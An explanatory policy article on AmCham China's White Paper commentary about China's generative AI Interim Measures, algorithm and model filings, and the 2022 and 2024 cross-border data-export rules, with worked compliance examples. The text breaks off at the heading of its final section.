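# AmCham China's white paper commentary on China's generative AI and data-export rules

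## The White Paper, its authors and its readers

The American Chamber of Commerce in the People's Republic of China (AmCham China) is a Beijing-based association of companies. Each spring it publishes the *American Business in China White Paper*, a volume of recommendations to the Chinese and US governments. In the chapter on information and communications technology (ICT), the chamber comments on China's rules for data, networks and digital services.

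Three sets of rules matter here. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, set requirements for companies that offer the Chinese public services that generate text, images or other content. *AI Watch*, by the law firm White & Case, describes them as China's first regulation specific to such services. Algorithm filing rules require certain online services to register details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and data. The data-export rules determine when a company must get the CAC's clearance, or complete a lesser formality, before sending data out of the country. The CAC is involved in all three. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* says the CAC has led the regulation of algorithms piece by piece, as problems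 came up.

AmCham China has publicly argued at length about data exports but hardly at all about generative AI or algorithm filing, partly because of how it produces the White Paper.

### Who writes the ICT chapter

The chamber traces its history to 1919. AmCham China's *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025) gives its membership as around 800 American businesses. Its governors for 2024 included people from the large technology companies Apple, Intel and Microsoft, as well as from Boeing, Honeywell, MetLife and Mars (AmCham China, 2024).

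Volunteers from member companies write the White Paper. Colm Rafferty, then the chamber's chairman, opened AmCham China's *2023 American Business in China White Paper* (2023) by thanking the people who had built a consensus within their industries and drafted its 40 chapters. The chamber's ICT Committee does this work for ICT. AmCham China's *Information and Communications Technology Committee* (2024), the committee's plan for the year, lists a membership of more than 60 companies and 200 individuals. The co-chairs in 2024 were Wenjie Gu of Zoom and Joanna Mao of the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), a trade association for US technology firms in China.

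The committee drafts and translates the White Paper in the first quarter, publishes it in the second and delivers it to ministries in the second half of the year. It also gathers members' comments on draft regulations for the central government, holds closed-door briefings with officials and sends delegations to the provinces. So a complaint missing from the White Paper may still have reached a regulator.

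The English and Chinese texts of the 2023 White Paper, printed on facing pages, do not always match. In English, the chamber complains that the CAC's security assessment of data exports imposes heavy costs "without significant benefits to core national security interests". The Chinese version, which is presumably the one Chinese officials read, says the assessment does not benefit those interests at all. The chamber also reuses text from year to year. Its main request to Beijing in 2023 repeats the 2022 request word for word, then adds three points and notes that a decree has already dealt with one of them. In a passage on cloud computing, the English version says a draft notice was still unpublished at the end of 2022, while the Chinese version says the end of 2020. Much of the 2023 chapter therefore probably survived into later editions, but we can only guess which parts.

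The chapter gives the view of a committee whose list of active members has well over a hundred names, more than its headline count of companies. The list includes Apple, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, but also Alibaba, Ericsson, SAP and Sony. It also includes banks, carmakers, drug companies, law firms, PepsiCo and the China arm of the National Basketball Association.

The chapter is therefore not simply the position of the big American technology companies, or even a purely American one. Alibaba sells cloud computing and AI models in China, and the 2023 chapter contains a request that China open its cloud market to foreign-invested companies, which would bring Alibaba more competition. A committee like this will find it easiest to agree on problems that nearly all its members share, such as sending staff records to a head office abroad, and harder to agree where they are rivals. This is a tentative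 inference from the list. The 2023 chapter carries no drafters' names, and being listed is no evidence that Alibaba or Google wrote or approved any particular sentence.

### Who receives it

In its 2024 plan, the committee said it meant to deliver the White Paper to three central agencies: the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). For the 2024 edition, only the delivery to MIIT is on the public record. AmCham China (2024) reported that its president, Michael Hart, led a delegation to MIIT on 29 October 2024 and formally presented the book to Vice Minister Xiong Jijun. The notice describes the conversation only as covering key issues for American businesses. That autumn the chamber also took the book to the intellectual property office, a friendship association and, as AmCham China (2024) reported, the agriculture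 ministry.

The known recipients of the 2025 edition have less to do with generative AI and data exports. AmCham China (2025) announced deliveries to the customs administration on 11 July and the Ministry of Commerce on 14 July, with tariffs, rare earths and market access on the agenda. CNIPA (2025), the intellectual property office, confirmed that Hart gave it another copy. AmCham China (2025) also reported that another delegation visited the State Council's Development Research Center, a government think tank, on 30 October. For the 2026 edition, AmCham China (2026) reported meetings with senior officials on 17 June but did not name their agencies.

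The CAC has received the White Paper before. AmCham China (2017) described a first delivery meeting that year, where members raised the ambiguity of the Cybersecurity Law, the data-export rules and the treatment of critical information infrastructure (networks and systems the state considers vital). Zhao Zeliang, a director general at the CAC, answered them in person. More recently, AmCham China reported in an undated notice that its leaders had met a CAC vice minister, Wang Jingtao, at a conference in Zhejiang province, where Hart spoke in favor of "trusted data flows". The chamber did not present that meeting as a delivery. The last known contact with MOST over the White Paper was in July 2022, when Hart briefed a vice minister on that year's edition (AmCham China, 2022).

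There is no known public record of MOST or the CAC receiving the 2024 or 2025 edition, the two that matter most here. The CAC has the most say over all three sets of rules. The chamber may well have sent copies without announcing it, since in 2017 it held more than 20 delivery meetings, far more than its recent notices mention.

### The editions and who can read them

The White Paper has stayed roughly the same size, though more people now write it. AmCham China (2024) called the 2024 edition the longest yet. The figures for the next two editions come from AmCham China's press releases (2025, 2026).

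| Edition | Released | Size | Drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (25th) | April 2023 | 40 chapters, more than 550 pages | no figure given |
| 2024 (26th) | Late April 2024 | More than 30 chapters | no figure given |
| 2025 (27th) | 25 April 2025 | 37 chapters, more than 600 pages | More than 100 |
| 2026 (28th) | 23 April 2026 | 37 chapters, more than 600 pages | More than 200 |

Anyone can read the full 2023 edition on the chamber's website, but later editions go to members. AmCham China offered non-members the 2024 edition as a hard copy for RMB 680 and did not sell a digital copy separately. For the 2026 edition, AmCham China (2026) mentions only a download link e-mailed to members. No open copy of the 2024 or 2025 ICT chapter has been found in English or Chinese, so public information about those two chapters comes from the chamber's press releases, magazine articles and lists of priorities.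 A request that appears only in the 2023 edition is therefore evidence of what the chamber wanted in April 2023.

The magazine articles cover ICT only briefly. AmCham China's *Key Takeaways from the 26th Annual American Business in China White Paper* (2024) contains a general call for lighter rules on data transfers. AmCham China's *Balancing Risk and Resilience* (2025), which covers the following edition, has one bullet point on ICT and cybersecurity. It says that companies still find the cyber laws ambiguous, and that the chamber suggests more "sandbox" trials (limited tests under a regulator's eye) and clearer procedures for cross-border data. The article also lists AI among several industries subject to conflicting US and Chinese rules. Neither article mentions the Interim Measures or algorithm filing.

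### The Recommendation Scorecard

Every edition includes a Recommendation Scorecard, a table that lists each chapter's main recommendation from the previous year, a rating of progress on it, and the main recommendation for the new year. The ratings of high, moderate or low reflect how much progress members think officials have made. There is no outside assessor and no published test for what counts as moderate.

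The 2023 Scorecard shows how much a rating depends on who gives it. The banking drafters had asked China to clarify "important data", a legal category of data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest, and saw moderate progress. The insurance drafters had asked for clearer definitions of several terms, including "important data", and saw low progress.

In 2023 the White Paper gave ICT two "Low Progress" ratings, one for the Chinese government and one for the US government. The rating for China concerned a request to define the terms of the Cybersecurity Law narrowly, not the data-export rules as such. The rating for the US is more surprising, since the committee's main request to Washington in 2022 was to work with Chinese agencies in international forums on frameworks for the ethical use of AI. After the low rating, the committee instead urged Washington to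 base policy on long-term interest and consult business.

The chamber has not openly published an ICT rating for 2024, 2025 or 2026, and its releases give only a general picture. It reported moderate or low progress in most areas in 2024, though banking and capital markets reached "high" on cross-border data flows. In 2025 it reported low or no progress in most chapters. The banking result suggests that some companies found the data rules easier by 2024, but it is no substitute for an ICT rating, because banks answer to financial regulators as well as the CAC and different people draft their chapter.

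### What the 2023 chapter covered

The 2023 ICT chapter is the last one open to everybody, which makes it the baseline for what follows. It takes up eleven pages in English and eleven in Chinese, under five main headings:

- data governance, meaning requirements to store data in China, limits on sending it abroad and the protection of personal information;
- the Cybersecurity Law, with its security grades for IT systems, reviews, inspections and rules on reporting software flaws;
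- the Cryptography Law;
- export controls;
- market access, chiefly for cloud computing, other telecoms services and government procurement.

AI has no heading of its own but appears in two places. Under export controls, the chamber discussed a Chinese draft from December 2022 that would have added detail to the restrictions on exporting technology for "personalized information push", the kind of algorithm that picks what a user sees next. The chamber objected that this would hamper international cooperation on data and AI. In its closing recommendations to Beijing, the chamber said China "should avoid isolating its AI technological development". There it also urged China to take a leading part in global work on AI governance, ethics and standards, and asked governments in general to publish public-sector data in usable formats.

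The chapter mentions neither generative AI nor algorithm filing. Generative AI is absent because the edition came out four months before the Interim Measures took effect. Timing explains the absence of algorithm filing less easily, since the duty had applied since March 2022 and the committee had a year to object. AI is also missing from the committee's list of strategic topics for 2024, when the Interim Measures were already in force. That list has cross-border data transfer, data localization, the Cybersecurity Law, cryptography, export control and cloud computing. The public evidence suggests that the committee was focused on data, although the 2024 plan was marked as subject to change and the drafters could have added a passage on AI without listing it as a priority.

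### The chamber's priorities, 2024 to 2026

In addition to the individual chapters, the chamber has a short list of policy priorities for the whole organization, which it revises every year. Members met in Beijing in February 2024 to propose ideas for that year's list. AmCham China's *2024 Policy Priorities* (2024) gives data a prominent place. Its three priorities were high-level dialogue between the two governments, consistent and clear policymaking, and equal market access. Under the second, the chamber asked the CAC by name to take "a less burdensome approach to cross-border data transfer requirements". Under the third, it asked for the restrictions themselves to be narrower.

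The 2025 list also had three items: stability in economic relations, more exchanges between people, and fair and transparent policymaking. Data was less prominent than before. The chamber still counted "rigid data transfer regulations" among the barriers to growth, but it made no specific request about them. It did ask Chinese authorities to hear companies' concerns before finalizing a policy, a request that would apply to AI rules as much as to any others.

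For 2026 the chamber published five priorities, covering trade and bilateral relations, clear policy and consistent enforcement, fair market access, engagement between people and governments, and the recovery of consumer demand. None of the five headings is about data, and none of the priorities published in these three years is about AI. Members still appeared to worry about data, however. Chen (2026), reporting on the 2026 edition for the South China Morning Post, found that the chamber credited China with "incremental" advances in clarifying how it governs cross-border data, alongside widespread concern about uncertainty in its national security rules.

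## Generative AI services and algorithm filing

The chamber has said little in public about AI, but its members have had to follow Chinese AI rules since 2022. The main rules for a company with a chatbot or an image generator are the Interim Measures, 24 articles that the CAC, MIIT, MOST and four other agencies issued in July 2023.

### Who the Interim Measures cover

Article 2 of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such services to that public. The Measures do not define "the public", which causes most of the uncertainty for business.

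The Measures apply to providers wherever they are incorporated, as White & Case points out. A company can be a provider under Article 22 even if it only supplies its model to other companies through a programming interface (API), which their software uses to call the model.

Article 17 also requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (translation from Library of Congress, 2023) to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase comes from older internet regulation, where it covered forums, chat rooms, livestreams and other channels through which people air opinions or organize. It does not obviously cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time.

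Companies still seem to read the phrase broadly, registering even tools that look unlikely to mobilize the public. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of the registration records up to April 2025, found entries for a shopping helper from IKEA and a GE Healthcare tool that answers questions about equipment manuals.

Two more articles of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, matter to foreign companies. Under Article 20, if a service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese law or the Measures, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies to take technical or other necessary measures, which in practice can mean blocking the service. Article 23 requires foreign investment in generative AI services to comply with China's foreign-investment laws. It sets no ownership limit of its own, so an investor has to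 check existing restrictions, including those on telecoms services.

### What changed from the draft

The CAC released draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Zeng, 2023). The final version was milder in most respects.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Serving the public; research and internal use exempt |
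| Security assessment | Every provider serving the public | Only services that meet the "public opinion" test |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take steps to improve accuracy |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it; no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Providers must check real names | No such duty in the Measures |
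| Fines | Up to RMB 100,000 under the Measures themselves | None of their own; other laws apply |
| Services and investment from abroad | No specific clause | Articles 20 and 23 |

The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) singled out the exemption for research and internal use, which is probably the most valuable change for the chamber's members, most of which use AI tools without selling them. In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, an article-by-article comparison, Cai (2023) judged the final duties more restrained and more encouraging to the industry. But the comparison also shows that the purpose clause gained a reference to national security.

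The timetable partly supports complaints about consultation. The CAC approved the Measures at a meeting on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed. Officials may have kept revising the text until the agencies issued it in July, and the changes suggest that they took some feedback into account. But companies had no chance to comment on the wording of Articles 20 and 23, the two clauses aimed at foreign providers and investors, because neither was in the draft.

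### The two filings

The algorithm filing, the older of the two, began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered media such as deepfakes, took effect on 10 January 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. They brought many generative tools into the same registry. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the registry as having grown into a cornerstone of Chinese AI regulation.

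A company goes through the algorithm filing as follows:

1. Within ten working days of launch, the provider opens an application in the CAC's online system. Under the deep-synthesis rules, a firm that supplies the technology to other companies files too.
2. It enters its name, the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. It attaches a self-assessment report and a description for the public.
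3. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to accept a complete application, issue a number and publish the entry. If documents are missing, the office must explain the refusal within the same period.
4. The provider displays the number on its website or app and reports later changes.

The 2022 rules set no minimum standard for an algorithm's output. The generative AI filing is more demanding in this respect, although its name does not appear in the Interim Measures. Regulators developed it in practice from the security assessment in Article 17. Providers apply to their provincial CAC office before launch, and the national CAC publishes the successful filings. The application includes a form, a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and test questions.

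The tests follow TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee. It names 31 risks, in groups that run from violations of "socialist core values" through discrimination and commercial wrongdoing to infringement of personal rights. The company checks three things:

- **Training data.** Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 98% must be acceptable.
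- **Answers.** The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

Under the last requirement, a model that declines every question about Chinese history or politics fails, so a foreign developer cannot pass simply by making its filters stricter.

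If a company's app calls a model that already has a filing, the company can take a simpler route and register the app with the local CAC office. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports official totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered apps by the end of 2025. More than half of the filings and about three quarters of the registrations came in that year.

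### One assistant, three groups of users

Suppose an American software company runs an AI assistant on its own model, using servers in the United States. It wants to offer the same product to its staff in China, Chinese business customers and the general public.

When only the company's own staff use the assistant, Article 2 of the Measures exempts it, so neither filing applies. The company must still comply with data law. When an employee in Shanghai types a customer's details into the assistant, those details leave China, and the company may need a clearance or other formality under the data-export rules. The Measures also give no guidance on whether the exemption covers outside contractors or a distributor's staff who log in to the same tool.

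For business customers, the filing requirements depend largely on how the customer uses the assistant. If a bank's employees use it to summarize internal documents, the software company can argue that it serves the bank and not the public. That reading is reasonable, but the Measures do not confirm it, and a regulator could cite the clause on APIs against it. If the bank puts the assistant into an app for its depositors, the service reaches the public. The bank then probably has to file or register, and the underlying model needs its own filing. The software company could limit the assistant to the bank's staff by contract, which would help but would not bind the CAC.

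Nearly all the requirements apply to the third version, which is open to anybody in China. A general assistant will get questions about politics, so the company should expect to need the security assessment and both filings, along with any telecoms licence that applies and labels on the assistant's output. A Chinese subsidiary would be the natural applicant. The company could avoid filing its own model by switching to a Chinese one that already has a filing and registering the app locally. If it neither files nor switches, and serves Chinese users from abroad, it risks being blocked under Article 20. The main doubt is whether narrow products need to file. An assistant that only explains the company's own software has little to do with public opinion, but the GE Healthcare filing suggests that companies would rather file than argue that they are exempt.

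### Foreign models in China

Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises European companies, reported in *Why foreign AI companies are under pressure in China* (2024) that no foreign large language model had a filing in China. It published the note on 8 May 2024 and last updated it on 28 May 2025, so the note does not cover later filings.

Trivium China's records fit this picture. In April 2025 the two registries held 3,739 entries, and Trivium China could link 19 of them, or 0.5%, to foreign multinationals. Those 19 entries came from 13 companies, including Amazon, HP, Samsung and Canva. All 19 have the long numeric codes of the algorithm registry, and none has the type of number used for generative AI filings. The companies had filed features such as customer-service bots and design tools, but on this evidence none had filed a foreign model for general use.

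That changed on 15 July 2026, when the CAC published filings for seven AI services on smartphones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that they included Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, along with services from Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese manufacturers. Apple filed through a Shanghai subsidiary. Its filing number contains the digits 20250616, which the pattern of other numbers suggests are a date. If so, Apple waited about 13 months from that date for publication.

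Foreign companies now have generative AI filings, but it is less clear whether any foreign model has one. Alibaba told 可 (2026), in *苹果AI完成国内备案，千问、百度各有合作侧重*, that its Qwen model would supply Apple's service with text and image understanding and content generation. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) describes an MIIT record for Apple's folding phone that lists Apple Intelligence separately from two Alibaba models. The separate listing suggests that Apple has its own model, perhaps a small one that runs on the phone, but the record does not show who trained it. There is no known filing for a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

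The launch has been gradual. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in October that a test version would arrive that month with translation, writing tools and image cleanup, but without the AI-powered Siri. In November AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) reported that Apple had extended its registration to tablets and computers.

Apple and Alibaba both belong to the ICT Committee, but a rule that steers foreign companies toward Chinese models delays Apple and reduces its control, while bringing Alibaba a customer. Alibaba and its affiliates also had 66 entries in the registries by April 2025, more than any other company, so they have already done much of the work of complying. These different interests may be one reason the chamber has not campaigned against the filings, although there is no public evidence of a disagreement within the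 committee.

### What the chamber has asked for

The public record contains no request on generative AI or algorithm filing from the 2024 edition of the white paper. The technology section of AmCham China's summary of that edition deals with export controls and investment screening. No comment from the chamber on the April 2023 draft has come to light either, though the ICT Committee may have sent some privately.

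The 2025 requests are broader and relate to AI only indirectly. AmCham China asked for a formal way for companies to give feedback on policies while officials are still developing them, and reported that many members felt they had too little time or guidance to adapt to new rules. In the chamber's survey, a third of members saw the regulatory environment improving and 28% saw it getting worse. Its calls for clearer rules and more sandbox trials concerned cyber laws and cross-border data, and there is no public evidence that it wanted a sandbox for AI models.

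AI first appears by name in 2026. According to Caixin's *U.S. Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens, AmCham China Says* (2026), the White Paper called for officials to seek more feedback from foreign businesses in emerging fields such as AI. This request concerns how China makes its rules and doesn't specify what the chamber wants in them. Xu's article also reports Michael Hart's view that the U.S. and China, and their companies, will probably develop separate AI standards, with little chance of agreement soon.

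These requests are modest. A second round of comments on the Interim Measures would have let companies respond to Articles 20 and 23, and a definition of "the public" would settle much of the doubt about how the measures apply to business customers. American developers would still face their hardest obstacle, which is that their models have to meet China's political content standards. The chamber has made no public request about those standards.

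### The case for the rules

The regulators explained the Measures in an official question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. They said generative AI had spread false information, infringed personal data rights, weakened data security and produced biased results, and that the Measures were meant to encourage the technology while managing these risks. Political control is plainly also a large part of the purpose, since the Measures forbid output that threatens state power or national unity.

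The filings also serve the more ordinary regulatory aim of traceability. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, officials can look up who runs it and what the company said about its safeguards. Trivium China says that the public also has access to a list of China's public-facing generative tools, and that the United States has nothing like it.

Scholars disagree about how restrictive these rules are. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Measures and local AI legislation give the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly as signals that inform and coordinate the industry, which helps it grow. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, see a cycle in which Beijing leans toward control or growth depending on how it views the economy and China's technological position.

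The registration figures support Zhang on one point, since a system that added 446 filings in a year is not stifling domestic AI. They are less reassuring for foreign companies. The same rules can be more burdensome for an American developer, which would have to adapt a global model to China's content standards, than for a Chinese one, whose engineers already work with them. The chamber's general request for equal treatment does not fully address this problem, because the filing rules already treat both companies alike on paper.

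### Rules added since the 2025 edition

China has kept adding rules for particular uses of AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists six areas: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, content labelling, ethics and human-like AI services. It notes that this approach lets regulators respond quickly. The drawback is that one product can fall under several sets of rules at once.

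The labelling rules came out in March 2025, just before that year's White Paper, and took effect on 1 September. Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated content where it could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. This adds work, but companies can plan for it because a mandatory technical standard sets out the form of the labels. The rules go some way toward providing the clarity the chamber asked for in 2025.

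Rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, followed. They cover services that simulate human personality and emotion. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a legal update for the end of 2025, described them as still in preparation. Morrison Foerster lists the final version, which the CAC issued with four other agencies. As with the business tool under Article 2, coverage may be unclear for an office assistant with a name and a friendly manner, since it depends on how much personality is enough to count.

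A grading system could help more than either. The Interim Measures provide for supervision by category and level of risk, which should mean lighter duties for a tool that answers questions about ultrasound machines than for a chatbot with millions of users. The security grading exists only in draft. Until regulators finish it, a company with a low-risk product has little guidance beyond the broad wording of Article 17 and what its provincial CAC office tells it.

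## Sending data out of China

China has relaxed its data-export rules since the 2023 White Paper, so we can compare what the chamber asked for with what changed.

### The three routes

Chinese law restricts the export of personal information and important data. Companies can generally send other data abroad freely.

Companies can legally send personal information out of China by three routes. In a security assessment, the CAC reviews a planned transfer and can refuse it. Under the standard contract, the company signs a set agreement with the recipient abroad and files it with the CAC. Under certification, an outside body checks and approves the company's transfers. Important data can leave China only after a security assessment.

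The rules in force from September 2022, which Creemers translated as *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), required an assessment in these cases:

- a company exported important data;
- an operator of critical information infrastructure exported any personal information;
- a company that handled more than 1 million people's personal information exported any personal information;
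- since 1 January of the previous year, a company had exported the personal information of more than 100,000 people, or the sensitive personal information (such as health records) of more than 10,000.

The CAC could add further cases. A company below these thresholds still needed a contract or certification, however little personal information it sent.

For an assessment, the company wrote its own risk report and applied through the provincial CAC office. Officials then had five working days to check the papers, seven to accept the case and 45 to decide it, with extensions for complicated cases. Even without extensions, an application could therefore take 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks. Approval lasted two years, but the company had to apply again sooner if, for example, a change in the recipient country's laws affected the security of the data.

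### The chamber's objections in 2023

The 2023 White Paper came out soon after the six-month grace period for existing transfers ended. In it, AmCham China argued that the number of people whose data a company exports is a poor measure of risk. The Chinese text, which is clearer on this point than the English, says that types of personal information differ, so quantity alone is not a meaningful indicator.

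This is only partly convincing. The rules did take account of the type of data, since the threshold for sensitive information was a tenth of the general one. Quantity can also create its own risk, because a large set of records can show patterns that a few records cannot. In the insurance chapter of the same White Paper, AmCham China asked regulators to consider how much personal information a company sends abroad in a given period instead of the size of its business. That criticism is stronger, because under the 2022 rules a company with more than a million customers needed an assessment to export a single customer's record.

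The chamber made a better case on staff records. Multinationals routinely send them to head office to run benefits, and the chamber said these transfers shouldn't count toward the thresholds or need an assessment. A Chinese subsidiary's payroll seldom has much to do with national security. There could be exceptions, such as a list of engineers at a defense supplier, but officials could treat those as important data without counting everyone else's payroll records.

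The chamber also called the application forms intrusive because they asked for the physical location of data centers and for IP addresses. The Measures mention neither. They require an application letter, the risk report, the contract with the recipient and any other necessary materials. The questions presumably come from the CAC's application guidelines, which include a standard form and a template for the risk report, according to Mondaq's *Guidelines for Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Applications*. Asking for the location of data centers is reasonable, because the CAC has to judge the laws and cybersecurity of the recipient's country, and the contract must state where the recipient will store the data. The need for IP addresses is less clear, and they could help an attacker if an application leaked.

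In its last objection, the chamber asked China to define "important data" carefully. The 2022 Measures defined it only by the harm that its leak or misuse could cause, so a company could not look up whether its own files qualified.

The chamber's proposed solution went too far, at least in the Chinese text. The English text asks for "clear carve-outs for the commercial sector", while the Chinese says that important data should not include commercial data at all. In the car industry, for example, Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) classes street images and traffic data from around military zones as important, along with some data on car-charging networks. Carmakers collect this data for commercial reasons, but a government could reasonably worry about where it goes.

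The chamber also wanted the definition of personal information to exclude business contact details, such as names, job titles and work e-mail addresses, as Singapore's law does. It urged China to join the APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules System, under which outside bodies certify companies against privacy standards shared by several Pacific economies.

### The security case

Regulators lose most of their power over data once it leaves the country. Chinese officials cannot inspect a server in Ohio, and a customer in Chengdu has little chance of redress if her details leak from it. The 2022 Measures therefore required the contract with the recipient to restrict onward transfers, provide remedies for breaches and give individuals a way to enforce their rights.

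The CAC defended the system in a set of answers on 9 April 2025, which Global Times reported in *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025). In the fuller translation in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, the CAC argues that many countries regulate data exports, that China's rules don't restrict most data, and that even important data can leave the country if an assessment finds no danger to national security or the public interest.

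However, the CAC's own figures partly support the chamber. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, and companies had declared important data in only 44 of them. The other 254 presumably covered only personal information. Some of those transfers may have carried real risks, but the CAC was putting much of its effort into them under a system justified mainly by national security.

The rules also apply to Chinese companies. In July 2026, China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* reported that Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, had been fined RMB 10 million for illegally exporting personal data, and described the case as a sign of tougher enforcement.

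### What changed in March 2024

On 22 March 2024 the CAC issued the Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, which took effect the same day and override the older rules where they conflict. The thresholds below come from Creemers' translation of the 2022 Measures and Hao's 2024 translation of the Provisions.

| Subject | 2022 rules | 2024 Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | 1 January of the previous year | 1 January of the current year |
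| Assessment: non-sensitive data | More than 100,000 people | 1 million people or more |
| Assessment: sensitive data | More than 10,000 people | 10,000 people or more |
| Company handling data on over 1 million people | Assessment for any export of personal information | No separate rule |
| Critical infrastructure operator | Assessment for any export of personal information | Same, unless an exemption applies |
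| Contract or certification | All smaller exports | Non-sensitive data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 |
| No formality for small exports | None | Non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people |
| Length of approval | Two years | Three years, with possible extensions of three more |

The Provisions also exempt some transfers regardless of size. A company needs none of the three routes to send personal information abroad when it must do so to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking or a money transfer. The same applies to emergencies and to staff data that a company must send for cross-border personnel management. The literal wording of the staff exemption requires the company to act under both lawful workplace rules and a collective contract. None of these exemptions covers important data.

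The Provisions relaxed the three routes, but companies still have to tell people about a transfer, obtain consent where the law requires it and assess the effect on privacy. The Provisions also left separate bans in place, including a 2019 order that generally stops banks from exporting customer data they collect for anti-money-laundering checks. The chamber had complained about that order in 2023.

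### One company under both sets of rules

A US company's Chinese subsidiary might send its head office the records of 3,000 employees and non-sensitive data on 150,000 customers in one calendar year. In this example, the subsidiary exports no important data, does not run critical infrastructure and handles data on fewer than a million people.

Under the 2022 rules, the subsidiary needs a security assessment because it has exported data on 153,000 people, which is over the limit of 100,000. The staff records make no difference, because the customers alone exceed the limit. If there were only 98,000 customers, though, the 3,000 employees would put the total over the limit, which is the situation the chamber objected to.

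Under the 2024 Provisions, the staff records need none of the three routes if head office really needs them and the company meets the conditions on workplace rules and contracts. The law blog Inside Privacy points out that these records also don't count toward the volume thresholds. The 150,000 customers fall between 100,000 and 1 million, so the company needs a standard contract or certification but no assessment. If the customers are travelers booking hotels abroad, the company may not need a contract or certification either. That exemption would be harder to claim for marketing analysis, which a booking does not require.

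The shorter counting period can matter as much as the higher threshold. Suppose the company exports data on 75,000 new customers in one year and another 75,000 in the next. Under the old rules, the total reaches 150,000 in the second year and triggers an assessment. Under the new rules, the company stays below 100,000 each year and needs no formality. But if the records contain health details, the numbers are far above the limit for sensitive data, and the company needs an assessment under either set of rules.

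### Important data since 2024

The Provisions did not list every kind of important data, but they reduced the risk for companies unsure whether their data qualified. Under Article 2, a company need not seek an assessment for data as important data unless the authorities have notified the company, or publicly announced, that the data is important.

In 2025, the CAC added a safe harbor that protects companies from administrative penalties for failing to identify and report important data, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). Once a company learns that it holds such data, it has two months to submit an assessment if it wants to keep exporting the data.

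Official definitions have also become more detailed. In its April 2025 answers, the CAC cited a newer definition covering data from specific fields, groups or regions, or data of a certain precision and scale, that could "directly endanger" national security or other public interests. It also referred companies to a 2024 national standard for identifying such data. Eight ministries issued data-export guidelines for the car industry that took effect on 1 July 2026 and, according to Mondaq (2026), tailor the rules to the industry's main activities.

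The problem remains in industries without this kind of guidance. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) calls important data "spotty" and warns that companies may export it without realizing it. According to the guide, data on critical minerals and supply-chain chokepoints is especially likely to qualify as important. The safe harbor should protect a company from a fine for an honest mistake, but the company could still have to rebuild a global IT system after receiving a notice.

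The CAC rejected only seven of the 44 applications that involved important data, or 15.9%. But it approved 325 of the 509 data items in those applications, leaving more than a third without approval.

### Free-trade-zone lists

The Provisions also let free trade zones draw up "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the three routes. A company that qualifies can export any data not on the list without using one of these routes. By April 2025 these lists covered 17 fields, including cars, medicines, retail and reinsurance, and a zone could adopt another zone's list for the same field.

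At first the schemes covered only companies in the free trade zones, a serious limitation because many multinationals have their Chinese headquarters in city centers. Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* (2026) reports that Beijing and Shanghai have extended their schemes to companies across each city. Beijing's new list covers nine industries, including AI and banking, and raises some thresholds. A company running clinical trials can send health data on up to 50,000 research subjects under a contract or certification, while the national rules require an assessment starting at 10,000.

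The subsidiary in the example might benefit if it were a retailer in Shanghai, since the city's list covers retail. It would have to file a form with the local CAC and report every year, but it could then export any customer data not on the list without a standard contract. A software company there would probably gain nothing, because the list covers only reinsurance, shipping, trade and commerce, and meteorology. China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026) also says that the benefit depends on the industry and the data.

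### The chamber's position from 2024 to 2026

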